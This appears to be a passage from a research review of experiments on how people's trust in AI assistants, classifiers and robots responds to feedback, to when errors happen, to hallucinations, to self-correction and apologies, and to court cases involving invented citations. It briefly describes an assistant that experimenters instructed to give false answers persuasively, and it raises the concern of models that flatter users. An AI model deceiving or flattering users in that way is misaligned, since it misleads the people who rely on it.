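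There are reasons to be cautious about this gap between opinion and behaviour. In Experiment 3, students without feedback rated the inaccurate assistant as less persuasive and more deceptive, but they did not rate it as wrong more often. The ratings in Experiment 2 are also hard to reconcile with one another, since students answering a separate question about errors thought the inaccurate assistant *less* likely to have made them than the mixed one. Students also gave their ratings at the end, so those who remembered rejecting advice may have inferred from this that the assistant was sometimes wrong.

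### Feedback and alarm-like aids

The one-line messages in Experiment 3 are the closest to an alarm in these experiments, because they named an answer and gave no reasons. With feedback, 25% of students accepted the last message from the accurate assistant and 6% accepted the last one from the inaccurate assistant. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. Students accepted answers more often in conversation (42%, against 17% for messages), but the assistant's track record did not have a significantly larger effect there. People therefore seem to need feedback to tell an accurate assistant from an inaccurate one even when they see only a bare signal rather than fluent prose.

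*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019) studied feedback with a more conventional warning aid. Eighty students in Tel Aviv judged from pictures of vertical bars whether a product was faulty. The aid showed a red cue for "sort out" or a green one for "pass". For half of the students, 90% of the cues of each colour were right, which made the aid better than the students alone. For the other half, 70% were right, which made it worse. Within each half, some students saw after every decision whether they had been right, and others did not.

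As in the digit experiment, compliance and reliance are shifts in the students' threshold after a red or a green cue.

| | Better aid, feedback | Better aid, no feedback | Worse aid, feedback | Worse aid, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Reliance | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Sensitivity of student and aid together (d′) | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Trust rating (1–5) | 3.4 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

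Feedback increased both compliance and reliance, with no sign that it affected one more than the other. It also improved the students' decisions when they used the better aid. Their d′ was about 1.8 when they worked alone, and the better aid raised it significantly only when they received feedback. With the worse aid, they would have done best to ignore the cues. They had good evidence that the cues were poor but still followed them to some extent, like the 61% who accepted a fifth answer from an assistant that had been wrong four times. Their d′ fell to 1.6 with or without feedback.

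Students without feedback did distinguish between the two aids. This only appears to contradict Jones and colleagues, because every student had first practised with the aid for 80 trials with feedback. By the end of practice, those with the better aid already trusted it more (3.35 against 2.53), and they continued to do so through 200 further trials. The experiment therefore shows that people can remember what feedback has taught them after it stops, but not that they could have learned it without feedback.

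The practice trials may also explain why feedback had no significant effect on trust ratings during the main part of the experiment. The abstract says that feedback increased trust, but the results do not support this, and among students using the worse aid, those who received feedback reported slightly lower trust. Feedback in that experiment therefore changed students' behavior but not their trust ratings, whereas in Jones and colleagues' Experiment 1 it changed both.

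### Judging an adviser by agreement

Some older experiments found that people can judge advisers without feedback. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018), people saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second and decided which contained more. They said how sure they were, heard the opinion of one of four recorded advisers, and then gave a final answer. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two were right 60%. Half of the 46 participants heard a tone when their final answer was wrong.

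Participants trusted the better advisers more and let them influence their answers more, and feedback made no significant difference to either effect. When the 23 participants who heard no tone were analyzed separately, the effect on influence was significant (p = .01), but the effect on trust ratings was not quite significant (p = .07). This is reasonable evidence that people can learn something about an adviser without feedback, but not that they learn as much as they would with it.

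They could do so because a good adviser tends to agree with a competent judge. If the participant is right with probability a, the adviser is right with probability b, and their errors are independent, then they agree with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

The first term covers the cases where both are right, and the second covers those where both are wrong. The experimenters adjusted the difficulty so that participants were right about 70% of the time. An adviser who was right 80% of the time would agree with them on about 62% of trials, and one who was right 60% of the time would agree on about 54%. Participants heard each adviser 100 times, so they had a chance to notice the difference. Pescetelli and Yeung argue that people also consider their own confidence. If someone contradicts an answer you are sure of, that person is probably wrong, but if you were only guessing, you learn little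 from the disagreement.

The same formula explains why Jones and colleagues' students could not use this method. They were right on half of the questions they discussed, so a = .5, and the formula gives an agreement rate of .5 whatever the value of b. An assistant that is always right therefore agrees with the student as often as one that is never right. Confidence didn't help either, because the students had been very sure of their wrong answers as well as their right ones. Across the four experiments, 45% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. On most everyday subjects, people who feel sure are right more often than that, so real users of a language model may learn more from disagreement than these students could.

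But agreement can also mislead. In a second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung separated agreement from accuracy. One adviser was right 80% of the time but agreed with the participant on only 60% of trials, while another was right 60% of the time but agreed on 80%. Participants who received feedback trusted accurate advisers more, although agreement also raised their trust somewhat. Without feedback, participants' trust ratings followed agreement and showed no effect of accuracy. Accuracy still had a small effect on how far they changed their answers (p = .05), which again suggests that behaviour and ratings measure different things.

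This result is worrying when applied to hallucinations. If a language model repeats a popular misconception, people who share it won't notice the error and may trust the model more because its answer matches their belief. The same applies to a model that tends to tell users what they want to hear.

Advice can also contain clues about its quality. In one of Yaniv and Kleinberger's tasks, as Jones and colleagues describe it, people estimated the year of historical events, and the adviser gave a year and a range. A very wide range shows the adviser is unsure. A wildly wrong year, such as 1450 for the signing of the American constitution, shows ignorance, and a nearly right one may remind people of something they half know. A question with two possible answers offers fewer such clues, because the wrong answer usually seems plausible to many people, and a language model can explain away whatever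 looks odd about it. Users who ask open questions may therefore notice more than Jones and colleagues' students did, at least when a hallucinated date or name is far from the truth.

### From instructed falsehoods to hallucinations

Jones and colleagues instructed their assistant to give these false answers, which is the main difference between them and hallucinations. They also told it to persuade, build rapport and never change its position. A model that hallucinates has no such instructions and may correct itself when the user questions it. GPT-5 kept its position in all 702 of its conversations, but GPT-4.5 occasionally dropped a false answer it was supposed to defend. Such a concession is a kind of feedback, so an ordinary chatbot might reveal more of its errors under questioning than the assistant in the experiment did.

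In other respects, the students were better placed than most users. They had committed to an answer before they used the assistant, so they could compare its claims with their own. They also knew that the assistant might be wrong, and the consent form had mentioned that the study involved deception. People who ask a chatbot because they don't know the answer have neither advantage.

Students also probably didn't react to the inaccurate assistant as if it were lying. Even those who saw all its errors thought it about as likely that the assistant had been mistaken (5.7 out of 7) as that somebody had told it to mislead them (5.9). If people can't tell deliberate falsehoods from honest mistakes, they may well respond to both similarly.

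The evidence that people fail to learn without feedback comes entirely from students at one university, aged about 21 on average, who earned nothing extra for correct answers. The adults in Experiment 4 all received feedback. All five conversations also took place in one sitting, and someone who uses the same model for months has far more chances to notice its errors.

But real models are wrong much less often than an assistant built to be wrong every time. If a model answers 5% of questions falsely, a user has about a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of seeing no false answers in five single-question conversations. The user would need dozens of answers to tell this model from one that is wrong 10% of the time, even if they learned the truth right after each answer. In practice, they often learn it late or never.

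## One visible error, early or late in a session

When a user recognises a false answer, the damage to trust may depend on timing. Studies of "error timing" often treat the error, its discovery and the measurement of trust as one moment, but they can be days apart. For example, a chatbot might give someone a wrong date on Monday, the person might find out on Wednesday, and a researcher might ask about trust on Friday.

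In the experiments below, people could see the error almost as soon as it happened, so the first two moments coincided. The researchers varied when the error came in the session, which also changed the time between the error and the final rating and the number of correct outputs that followed it.

### One false alarm in fourteen images

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people recruited online each saw 14 images labeled by an AI classifier. Some imagined they were military operators looking for security risks, and the others imagined they were moderators protecting teenagers from harmful social media posts. For each image, participants said whether they agreed with the label and then saw the correct one.

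The classifier made at most one mistake, which was always a false alarm. The mistake came on the first image, on the last, or at a random point in between, and some groups saw no mistake. A separate group of 117 people had judged beforehand which mistakes were severe and which were minor. With two settings, two levels of severity and four timings (counting no mistake as one), there were 16 groups of about 23 people. Participants rated their trust only once, after the last image, on a 12-item questionnaire.

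| Average trust (1–5) | Error first | Error at a random point | Error last | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Minor | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |
| Both | 3.11 | 3.16 | 3.01 | 3.33 |

The design assigned severity labels even to the groups without an error, where there was no error to describe. The best estimate of trust without an error is therefore those groups' combined figure, 3.33.

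A minor error by the classifier had no visible effect on trust, whether it came early or late in the session. Participants had just seen the correct label, so they knew about the mistake. Recognising an error is therefore not always enough to lower trust. A reader who notices that a chatbot has misspelled a name may likewise think no worse of it.

However, the severity of an error may have been unusually clear. In a sample from the paper's appendix, the feedback describes the mistake as "a very minor misclassification", whereas someone who catches a hallucination has to judge its severity alone.

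### Early and late errors did not clearly differ

Severity and timing both had significant effects on trust (p = .039 and p < .001), and the effect of timing depended on severity (p = .005). But these tests included the groups that saw no error, so part of the timing effect could come from seeing any error at all, whether early or late. When Freel and colleagues left those groups out, the effect of timing was only just significant (p = .047), and its interaction with severity was no longer significant (p = .08).

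They also compared the 16 groups in pairs. All the significant differences involved the military group that saw a severe error on the last image. Trust in that group was 0.74 to 0.91 points lower than in the military groups that saw a minor error or none. Trust did not differ significantly between that group and the military group that saw a severe error on the first image, which is the most important comparison for timing.

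Across both settings, trust was 0.26 points lower after a severe late error than after a severe early one. This difference is about two standard errors, which would be borderline even if it were the only comparison. For severe and minor errors combined, the gap between early and late errors was only 0.10 points. Freel and colleagues conclude that late, severe errors damage trust most. The averages fit this conclusion, but the evidence that late errors are worse than early ones is weak.

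None of the differences in the social-media setting was significant. Freel and colleagues infer that people are more forgiving when less is at stake, but this is doubtful too. Sixteen groups make 120 pairs, and the researchers used a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. With groups this small, a difference had to be more than about 0.6 points to be significant. In the social-media setting, people who saw a severe error at the end trusted the classifier 0.55 points less than one of the groups that saw no error. The corrected p-value was .34, which implies an uncorrected value of about .003. In the overall analysis, the setting did not significantly change the effect of severity or timing.

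The 0.55-point drop is uncertain. The two social-media groups that saw no error apparently had the same experience, yet their average trust differed by about 0.27 points. If the other no-error group is used for comparison, the drop after the severe late error is only 0.28 points.

### Fresh memories or missing successes

Freel and colleagues suggest two reasons why a late error might do more damage. One is *recency*, the tendency to give the latest events too much weight when looking back. The other is that an early error leaves time for trust to recover. For the second reason, they cite *The Trust Recovery Journey* by Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), an experiment on the timing of errors in AI advice. If trust falls after an error and rises with each correct output, a late error leaves trust lower at the end of the session because no correct outputs have followed it.

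Some of the participants' comments fit the second explanation. One person in the social-media setting, whose classifier got the first image wrong, thought it was a bad tool at first but later found it surprisingly good. Another participant also saw a wrong label first, and the run of correct labels that followed didn't change their view, because they now knew the classifier could make substantial mistakes.

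A single rating at the end can't separate the two explanations, as a rough calculation (not in the paper) shows. Compared with no error, a severe error cost 0.61 points of trust when it came last and 0.35 when it came first. Suppose that every error costs 0.61 points at the time and that each correct image then restores a fixed share r of the remaining loss. After k correct images,

remaining loss = 0.61 × (1 − r)^k

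An error on the first image has 13 correct images after it, so r must be about 4% for the remaining loss to be 0.35. But the figures fit equally well if trust did not recover at all during the session and people gave the last image about 1.7 times as much weight as the first when they filled in the questionnaire.

Either way, a severe early error probably still had some effect at the end, even after thirteen correct labels in a row. The difference of 0.35 is about three standard errors if the groups were of equal size.

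Repeated ratings would show whether trust dipped and recovered after an early error. Researchers could also wait a day before asking for the rating, without showing any more images. The difference between early and late errors should then shrink if late errors lower trust more because they are fresh in memory, but remain if they do so because no successes followed.

### A robot arm that failed first, last or in the middle

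Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues (2024), in *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence*, showed 53 people the same six videos of a robot arm fetching parts for a small table. The robot succeeded in two videos, partly succeeded in two and failed in two. The failures came first, in the middle or last, depending on the participant. After each video, participants rated how competently the robot had done that task. After the last video, they played a short memory game and then rated the robot as a whole.

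| Average rating (1–7) | Failures first | Failures in the middle | Failures last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence, average of the six ratings | 3.46 | 3.73 | 3.61 |
| Competence, looking back | 3.44 | 3.56 | 2.18 |
| Trust, looking back | 3.68 | 3.65 | 2.59 |

The order made no significant difference to how people rated the robot's work in each video. Looking back, though, those who had seen the failures last rated it much lower. Luebbers and colleagues take this as evidence of a recency effect.

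Simple recency doesn't fully explain the pattern. If recent events count for too much, people who saw the failures first and the successes last should have remembered the robot as more competent than they had rated it earlier. But their rating of its competence looking back (3.44) was almost the same as the average of their earlier ratings (3.46). Ending with failures did lower the robot's rating, so perhaps people give extra weight to a recent failure but not to a recent success.

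The experiment doesn't rule out recovery either. The questions between videos were about the task just shown, not about trust in the robot so far, so trust could have fallen with each failure and risen with each success while the ratings of single videos stayed the same. Luebbers and colleagues describe earlier work by Desai and colleagues that asked people about their trust at regular intervals. In that work, trust fell steeply when a robot became less reliable and rose slowly once the robot was performing well again.

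### Trust after every trivia answer

A study at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, measured both kinds of judgement with a language model. In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025) showed 68 people a model's answers to 20 trivia questions. The third answer contained an error. After every answer, participants rated how reliable it was and how much they trusted the model overall.

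Trust dropped immediately after the error, so at least some participants must have recognised it. It then recovered along a logarithmic curve, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. On such a curve, trust after n further answers is

trust = a + b × ln(n)

where a and b are constants. Going from one answer to four therefore adds as much trust as going from four to sixteen. If the recovery followed the curve exactly, about half of the gain over the 17 remaining answers came within the first four.

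Trust also recovered far more slowly than people's ratings of the answers. They soon judged the new answers reliable again, but they still trusted the model less than those ratings would suggest, and their comments expressed lasting distrust. This is direct evidence of recovery during a session, which a single rating at the end could not have provided.

Martell and colleagues had also hoped to speed up the recovery by giving each participant one of three kinds of help: confidence scores, explanations of what the system could do, or a way to give feedback and exert some control. Trust recovered in the same way with all three. Because every participant got one of them, the study doesn't show whether any was better than no help.

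The researchers warn that early errors may do irrevocable damage to trust, but this goes beyond their results. A logarithmic curve keeps rising, even if slowly, and 20 answers in one sitting are weak evidence of what happens over weeks. Everyone also saw the error at the same point, so the study can't show whether a later error would have done more or less harm.

This recovery is worrying for hallucinations because someone who catches one and then accepts three others without noticing might regain about as much trust as if those three answers had been true. None of these studies tested this, because each either had only correct answers or labels after its one error or had no hidden errors.

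### One bad investment in three rounds

In another experiment, trust recovered much faster. Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, took 294 South Korean adults who had invested in funds through three rounds of imaginary financial advice. About half had an AI adviser and the rest a human one. The advice was good in the first round. In the second, about two thirds of participants got bad advice and then learned that the recommended fund had lost money. About half of these also read an explanation of what had gone wrong. Participants rated their trust in every round.

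Han and Ko estimate that the adviser's loss of accuracy lowered trust in the second round by about 0.95 points on a seven-point scale, compared with trust among people whose adviser had stayed accurate. Most of that difference had disappeared by the end of the third round.

| Average trust (1–7) | Round 1 | Round 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 4.60 | 4.88 | +0.28 |
| Error in round 2, with explanation | 4.50 | 4.75 | +0.25 |
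| Error in round 2, no explanation | 4.55 | 4.73 | +0.18 |

Han and Ko describe the recovery as partial in one place and as an improvement on the starting level in another. Trust ended higher than it began, but it also rose among people who saw no error, so they are a better comparison than the starting level. After one good round, both groups that saw an error had regained nearly all the trust they had lost. They ended about 0.15 points below the people who saw no error, a gap that could be due to chance.

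The explanation probably did less to repair trust than Han and Ko conclude. They report that trust changed differently over the three rounds in the groups with and without an explanation (p < .001). But the two groups started with almost the same level of trust and finished at 4.75 and 4.73, so most of the difference must have been in the second round. According to the paper, participants rated their trust in that round *before* they read the explanation. Either the groups already differed by then, or some people saw the explanation earlier than described. In both cases, the explanation did not leave people with noticeably more trust at the end.

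The drop and recovery did not differ significantly between AI and human advisers. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, past errors reduced acceptance of GPT-5 more than acceptance of human advisers, but Han and Ko did not measure acceptance. Their participants only reported how they felt about imaginary investments.

It isn't clear why trust recovered after one round here but only slowly with the trivia answers. A bad investment may be easier to forgive, because even a good adviser cannot predict every fall in the market, while a trivia answer is either right or wrong. Each round of financial advice also had a visible outcome, and seeing the advice succeed may raise trust more than reading an answer that only looks right.

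### When early failures seem worse

Freel and colleagues cite a robot study that points the other way. In *How the Timing and Magnitude of Robot Errors Influence Peoples’ Trust* (2017), Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues had people read an illustrated story about living with a robot called Jace, which did ten household tasks. In the groups with errors, the robot got the first three and last three tasks wrong and did the middle four correctly. The errors were either trivial, such as bringing an orange instead of coffee, or severe, such as leaving a pet hamster outside in the cold. Finally, a kitchen fire broke out, and participants chose whether to leave it to the robot, deal with it without the robot, work together, or trust neither the robot nor themselves.

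Rossi and colleagues suggest that people trusted the robot less when the severe errors came at the beginning, but their results, from 154 people, hardly support this. They compared the number of people making each choice with the number expected if the robot's errors had made no difference, where a gap of more than about two standard errors counts as significant. The number who left the fire to the robot was 1.6 standard errors below expectation when the severe errors came first and 1.2 below when they came last. Neither gap is significant, and the two are too close together to show that the order mattered. The number who chose not to trust the robot was 0.6 standard errors above expectation when the severe errors came first and 0.8 above when they came last, a slight difference in the opposite direction to the one Rossi and colleagues suggest.

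Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, because no group saw errors only at the start or only at the end. A robot whose severe errors came early still made three trivial ones just before the fire. The study gives better evidence about severity. People were significantly more likely than expected to distrust the robot when it made severe errors at both the start and the end of the story.

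The two robot studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Luebbers and colleagues found clear harm from late failures, at least in retrospective ratings, while Rossi and colleagues found no reliable effect of order in either direction. The measures also differed, since participants in the first study rated what they had already seen and those in the second decided what to do next about a fire in a story.

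The effect of an error's timing on behaviour may also depend on how much control people have. *When Algorithms Err* (2023), a laboratory experiment on early and late mistakes by a prediction algorithm, found that timing no longer had a significant effect when people had more control over how they used the predictions. Chatbot users usually have a good deal of control, since they can take one sentence from an answer, ignore the rest or ask again. The timing of an error may therefore affect their behaviour less than it affects their trust ratings.

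## Learning later that earlier answers were false

In the experiments on error timing, people saw the mistake almost as soon as it happened. Someone who accepts a false answer from a chatbot may keep using it for weeks before finding out. Until then, the user counts the answer as a success, and may repeat it to others or spend money because of it. The discovery turns that success into a failure, and may also make the user doubt other answers they accepted in the same way.

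### No experiment varies the delay itself

To isolate the effect of when people learn that an answer was false, researchers would have to give everyone the same false answer, tell some people immediately that it was false and others a day or a month later, and keep everything else the same. No experiment on language models appears to have done this.

The way researchers usually study trust makes such an experiment unlikely. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies published between January 2023 and June 2025. Errors were only one of the nine design factors they covered, and 24 of the studies measured trust only by asking people about it. The closest experiments vary who corrects a false answer, or when a machine apologises for a mistake. Another study surveyed people who had come across hallucinations in everyday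 use.

### What users report about hallucinations

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports an online survey of 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, from December 2024 and January 2025. Five had never used a language model, so the results cover the other 187. Asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% said it had not changed, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one.

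Ryser and colleagues conclude that people adjust their trust to the task rather than losing it across all tasks. Some of the comments fit this conclusion. One participant trusted ChatGPT completely when a mistake would not matter, and "70–80%" when the answer had to be right. However, just over half of the participants reported losing some trust, and some who reported "no change" may have been sceptical from the start.

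The 49% who reported no change in trust may include people who had never noticed a hallucination. In the survey, 68% of participants said they had come across one, 18% said they had not and 14% were unsure. The results don't show how each group answered the question about trust, but the percentages set some limits. If everyone in the last two groups reported no change, only about a quarter of those who had noticed a hallucination did so (17 of 68 percentage points). If everyone who reported no change had noticed a hallucination, the share would be nearly three quarters (49 of 68). The 49% is therefore compatible with recognised hallucinations usually damaging trust or usually leaving it intact. A survey of this kind also can't count the hallucinations that participants missed.

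Some participants lost trust while filling in the questionnaire, which included an example of a hallucination. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". Another, who had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts, wondered about giving it up altogether. They had learned that a fluent answer could be false and that they might not have noticed, but neither seems to have learned that any particular answer was false. Both were reacting to something they had just read, so it is unclear how long the doubt lasted. Other participants, who already knew about hallucinations, described a more gradual loss of trust.

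### Why one discovery can cost a little or a lot

An invented example, which comes from none of these studies, shows how the same discovery can have such different effects. A user has received 20 answers from a model, and 4 of them were false. At the start, the user had no idea how reliable the model was and considered every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, which statisticians call a *uniform prior*. If the user counts c correct answers out of n, the best estimate of the chance that the next answer will be correct is

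estimated reliability = (c + 1) / (n + 2)

| What the user knows | Counted as correct | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|
| No error noticed | 20 of 20 | 21/22 = 0.95 |
| One false answer found | 19 of 20 | 20/22 = 0.91 |
| All four false answers found | 16 of 20 | 17/22 = 0.77 |
| Only checked answers count, and the single one checked was false | 0 of 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 |

For example, a user might receive 20 answers from a model that is right 80% of the time. If the user finds one error and still counts the other 19 answers as correct, their estimate of the model's accuracy barely changes and remains too high. If finding the error prompts the user to check every answer, the estimate ends up close to 80%.

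In this arithmetic, the delay doesn't change the user's final estimate, because 19 correct answers and one false one give 0.91 in any order. But it does change how far the estimate drops when the user learns of the error. If the first answer is false and the user learns this at once, the estimate falls from 0.50 to 0.33, then climbs as more answers come in. If the user learns about the same error after all 20 answers, the estimate falls only from 0.95 to 0.91. The drop is smaller because of the other answers the user has accepted in the meantime, including the three false ones that the user still believes.

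The last row of the table describes a user who no longer counts unchecked answers at all, and who has a reason for this. Until the discovery, the user took noticing nothing wrong as evidence that an answer was right. This is good evidence only if the user would have noticed a false answer, and the discovery shows that the user failed to notice at least one.

Let q be the share of answers that are false and d the share of false answers that the user would notice without help. The chance that an answer raises no suspicion is 1 − dq. A run of 20 such answers is strong evidence that q is low if d is close to 1, but no evidence if d is 0. The next table is for a user who starts with the same uniform prior, sees 20 answers that raise no suspicion, and is then told that one of them was false.

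| False answers the user expects to notice | Estimate before the discovery | Estimate after it |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Half | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| One in ten | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Users who don't change their opinion of their own vigilance stay in one row and lose at most about 0.2. The large losses come from changing rows. Someone who expected to notice nearly every false answer, and now expects to notice one in ten, falls from 0.95 to 0.46. Such a person could lose much of their trust even without learning that any particular answer was false, because moving down two rows in the middle column alone lowers the estimate from 0.95 to 0.66. This may be roughly what happened to the participants who began to doubt all their earlier answers after seeing one example.

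Real users don't calculate like this, and either reaction can be wrong. If a model is right 80% of the time, 0.91 is too high and 0.33 is far too low. The low figure is especially unreliable if the user checked that answer because it looked odd, since odd-looking answers are more likely to be false. Checking a few answers at random would work better. Five random checks would find one false answer on average, and one false answer in five gives an estimate of (4 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 0.71.

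Errors may also cluster in one kind of task. A user who discovers that the model invented a book title has good reason to doubt the other titles it supplied, but much less reason to doubt its spelling corrections.

### Who corrects the false answer

In the experiment with the consistently wrong assistant, Jones and colleagues found that without outside feedback, people's doubts about individual answers did not grow into distrust of the assistant. When people discover an error later, a colleague, a website or an expert has often confirmed it. Sometimes the chatbot corrects itself, which seems to damage trust less.

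In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) had 120 people chat with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and their favourite food. Drew then made a false claim about health, either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't sleep should stay in bed. After more small talk, a third of the participants learned from Drew that the claim was false, a third learned it from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, and a third from a web page.

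| Average (1–7 scales) | Drew corrects itself | Expert chatbot | Web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in belief in the false claim | 2.79 | 3.00 | 2.61 |
| Drew's trustworthiness | 5.59 | 4.79 | 4.76 |
| Drew's expertise | 5.52 | 4.72 | 4.78 |

All three corrections reduced belief in the claim by similar amounts, but people trusted the chatbot, Drew, about 0.8 points more when Drew made the correction. Some took the correction as a sign of honesty or as evidence that the chatbot could learn. In the other groups, some participants reinterpreted the conversation. One thought Drew had been so friendly to hide its lies, and another decided that it had seemed credible only because it was pleasant. Learning about an error later can therefore change how people interpret earlier exchanges that contained no error.

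Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction was the only method that did not damage the chatbot's credibility. However, they measured trust only after the correction and had no group that never learned of the error, so the 0.8-point gap could mean that outside correction lowered trust, that self-correction raised it, or both. The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of delay, because the whole conversation took about 15 minutes and the correction came at the same stage for everyone.

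Chatbots also don't reliably correct themselves. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found that language models sometimes retract a wrong answer without prompting but usually don't, even when they have the knowledge to recognise the mistake. Users will usually have to find the error themselves or hear about it from someone else.

### When to own up

In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration*, Klein, Wurm and colleagues (2026) varied when a chat-based assistant told participants about its mistakes. The assistant ran on a language model and helped participants build toy cars out of Lego. Participants trusted it significantly more if it told them about its mistakes than if it made no attempt to repair trust, and telling them early tended to work better than telling them late.

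Two earlier experiments with a simulated robot found the reverse. In Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016), *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, people followed a robot through a virtual office building to a meeting room. When a fire alarm then went off, 71% of those it had led directly there followed it again, compared with 24% of those it had led on a detour. An apology or a promise to do better made no significant difference if it came straight after the detour, but it restored trust if it came during the fire, as people chose which way to run.

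Nayyar and Wagner (2018), in *When Should a Robot Apologize?*, repeated the experiment and tried to find out why timing mattered.

| Share who followed the robot after a detour | Message straight after the detour | Message at the moment of decision |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 40% | 79% |
| Repeat | 23% | 70% |
| Repeat, less time between detour and fire | 33% | 58% |
| Repeat, no emergency | 42% | 50% |

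Shortening the gap made the early message more effective and the late one less effective, as would be expected if people gradually forget both the apology and the mistake. But with about 35 people in each group, neither change was statistically significant. Robinette and colleagues suggest another reason, that a promise to do better "next time" is less convincing than one about the decision at hand.

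Both robot experiments excluded everyone who could not remember the message afterwards, including 234 of 558 people in the repeat. If an early message is easier to forget, the people left in the two groups may have differed in attentiveness. Readers who missed an error in the reasoning-chain experiment probably differed from the rest in a similar way. The effect of timing is so large that a difference in attentiveness may not fully explain it.

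Differences between the tasks may explain the disagreement with Klein and colleagues. A builder who hears about a mistake early can fix it before adding more bricks, whereas nothing in the virtual office depended on the detour once it was over. People in the office had also seen the detour, so they knew about the error before the robot apologised. Robinette and colleagues advise that robots wait to apologise until the next time someone has to decide whether to trust them. This would be bad advice for a chatbot, because its user often doesn't know about the error yet and would go on believing something false until the apology came.

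### Apologising for a made-up source

Konopka and Wiesche tested ways for a chatbot to win back trust after a simulated failure. According to TU Dortmund's summary of the experiment, which had 261 participants, human-like responses such as apologies restored trust about as well as technical explanations.

In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) compared apologies for different errors. They showed 162 people short exchanges between a chatbot and a woman called Alice. In one, the chatbot gave her a reference to an article that did not exist, and in another it got a reservation time wrong. In the third, it suggested nursing or teaching to Alice, who liked problem solving, and she asked whether it would have told a boy the same. Participants chose between a bare "I'm sorry", an apology that explained the error and one that acknowledged the trouble it might have caused.

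People preferred the explanation when the error was a wrong time, and the apology that acknowledged the harm when it was biased advice. Explanations came out slightly ahead for the invented article, but no difference there was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Participants also said whether they would trust the chatbot to be right the next time. They were significantly less willing to trust it after the invented article than after the wrong time (p = .002). The two errors did not differ significantly in how angry people expected to be or whether they would stop using the chatbot. The wrong time had an innocent explanation, since the chatbot had apparently mixed up two time zones, and this may have contributed to the difference in trust. The difference also may not hold for fabrications and ordinary factual mistakes in general, because the study used only one example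 of each. A fabricated detail in a restaurant review, for example, might bother people less than a wrong dose in a medical answer.

The participants were also imagining themselves in Alice's place, and Alice notices every error by her next message, when she has not yet cited the invented article in an essay. The chatbot offers a replacement article, which is real, and Alice replies that it sounds right. Nothing suggests that she looked it up, even though she had just caught the chatbot inventing one. If real users do the same, an apology could restore their trust before they have checked whether the new answer is correct.

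### Invented citations in court

Court records show what happens when false answers are discovered late better than most sources do, because filings are public and opposing lawyers have good reason to check them. One example is *Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Avenue*, an American trademark dispute. According to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*, a defence lawyer filed a brief supporting a motion to dismiss. The opposing lawyers checked it and told the court that it contained 13 fake citations and 8 real cases with invented quotations. They suggested that its author had used ChatGPT or a similar model.

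The court ordered the lawyer to explain why it should not strike out the motion. His reply and a new brief also contained false citations. Judge Katherine Polk Failla eventually issued a decision of more than 30 pages. According to the National Law Review, she observed that the threat of sanctions had clearly not deterred him.

The lawyer knew about the errors, had official confirmation of them and faced a penalty, yet he did not check his citations properly. He may still have trusted the tool, or he may have been careless or short of time. His case shows that people can discover an error without changing their habits, and a trust rating taken after he learned of the errors might have predicted his behaviour badly.

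A case in Guam shows the delays more clearly. According to Guam Courts' *Decision and Order Imposing Sanctions* (2026), a lawyer filed a brief with 31 citations on 11 June 2025. Two weeks later, the other side pointed out in its reply that one of the cited decisions did not exist. The court then looked more closely and, in a series of orders from August onwards, listed at least 13 faulty citations. It imposed sanctions in April 2026. The court also asked whether the lawyer had used AI without checking the results. He answered that he had filed a preliminary version of the brief instead of the corrected one, which leaves it unclear whether a language model was the source of the errors.

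The errors came to light in stages, as in the invented example. Under the same formula, a reader who knew of one bad citation and assumed that the other 30 were sound would put the brief's reliability at 31/33, or 0.94. After the court's count, the figure is 19/33, or 0.58. The first discovery gave little indication of how many citations were bad, and it was useful mainly because it led somebody to check the rest.

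Two weeks is probably less time than it usually takes to discover a false chatbot answer, because few people have an opponent who checks everything they write for mistakes. The cases that courts learn of are also an unusual sample, because they include only errors that somebody caught.

### Costs that the user cannot recover

A user may already have lost money or time when they learn that an answer was false. The size of that loss doesn't show how often the model is right. A wrong date does little harm in a pub quiz and a lot in a visa application, but it counts as one error in both cases. The harm from accepting a false claim does matter a lot, though, under the rule for when to check one. Someone who has just learned how harmful a mistake can be may sensibly check more from then on, without believing that the model has become less reliable. Researchers who measured only checking or acceptance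 would probably record this as a loss of trust.

Some evidence suggests that people rely less on AI advice after it harms them. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), people made predictions with advice from an AI system. When following the advice had made someone's prediction worse, they gave it less weight on the next task, but only if they had seen the outcomes. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis, and a less accurate prediction is a mild harm compared with a lost court case.

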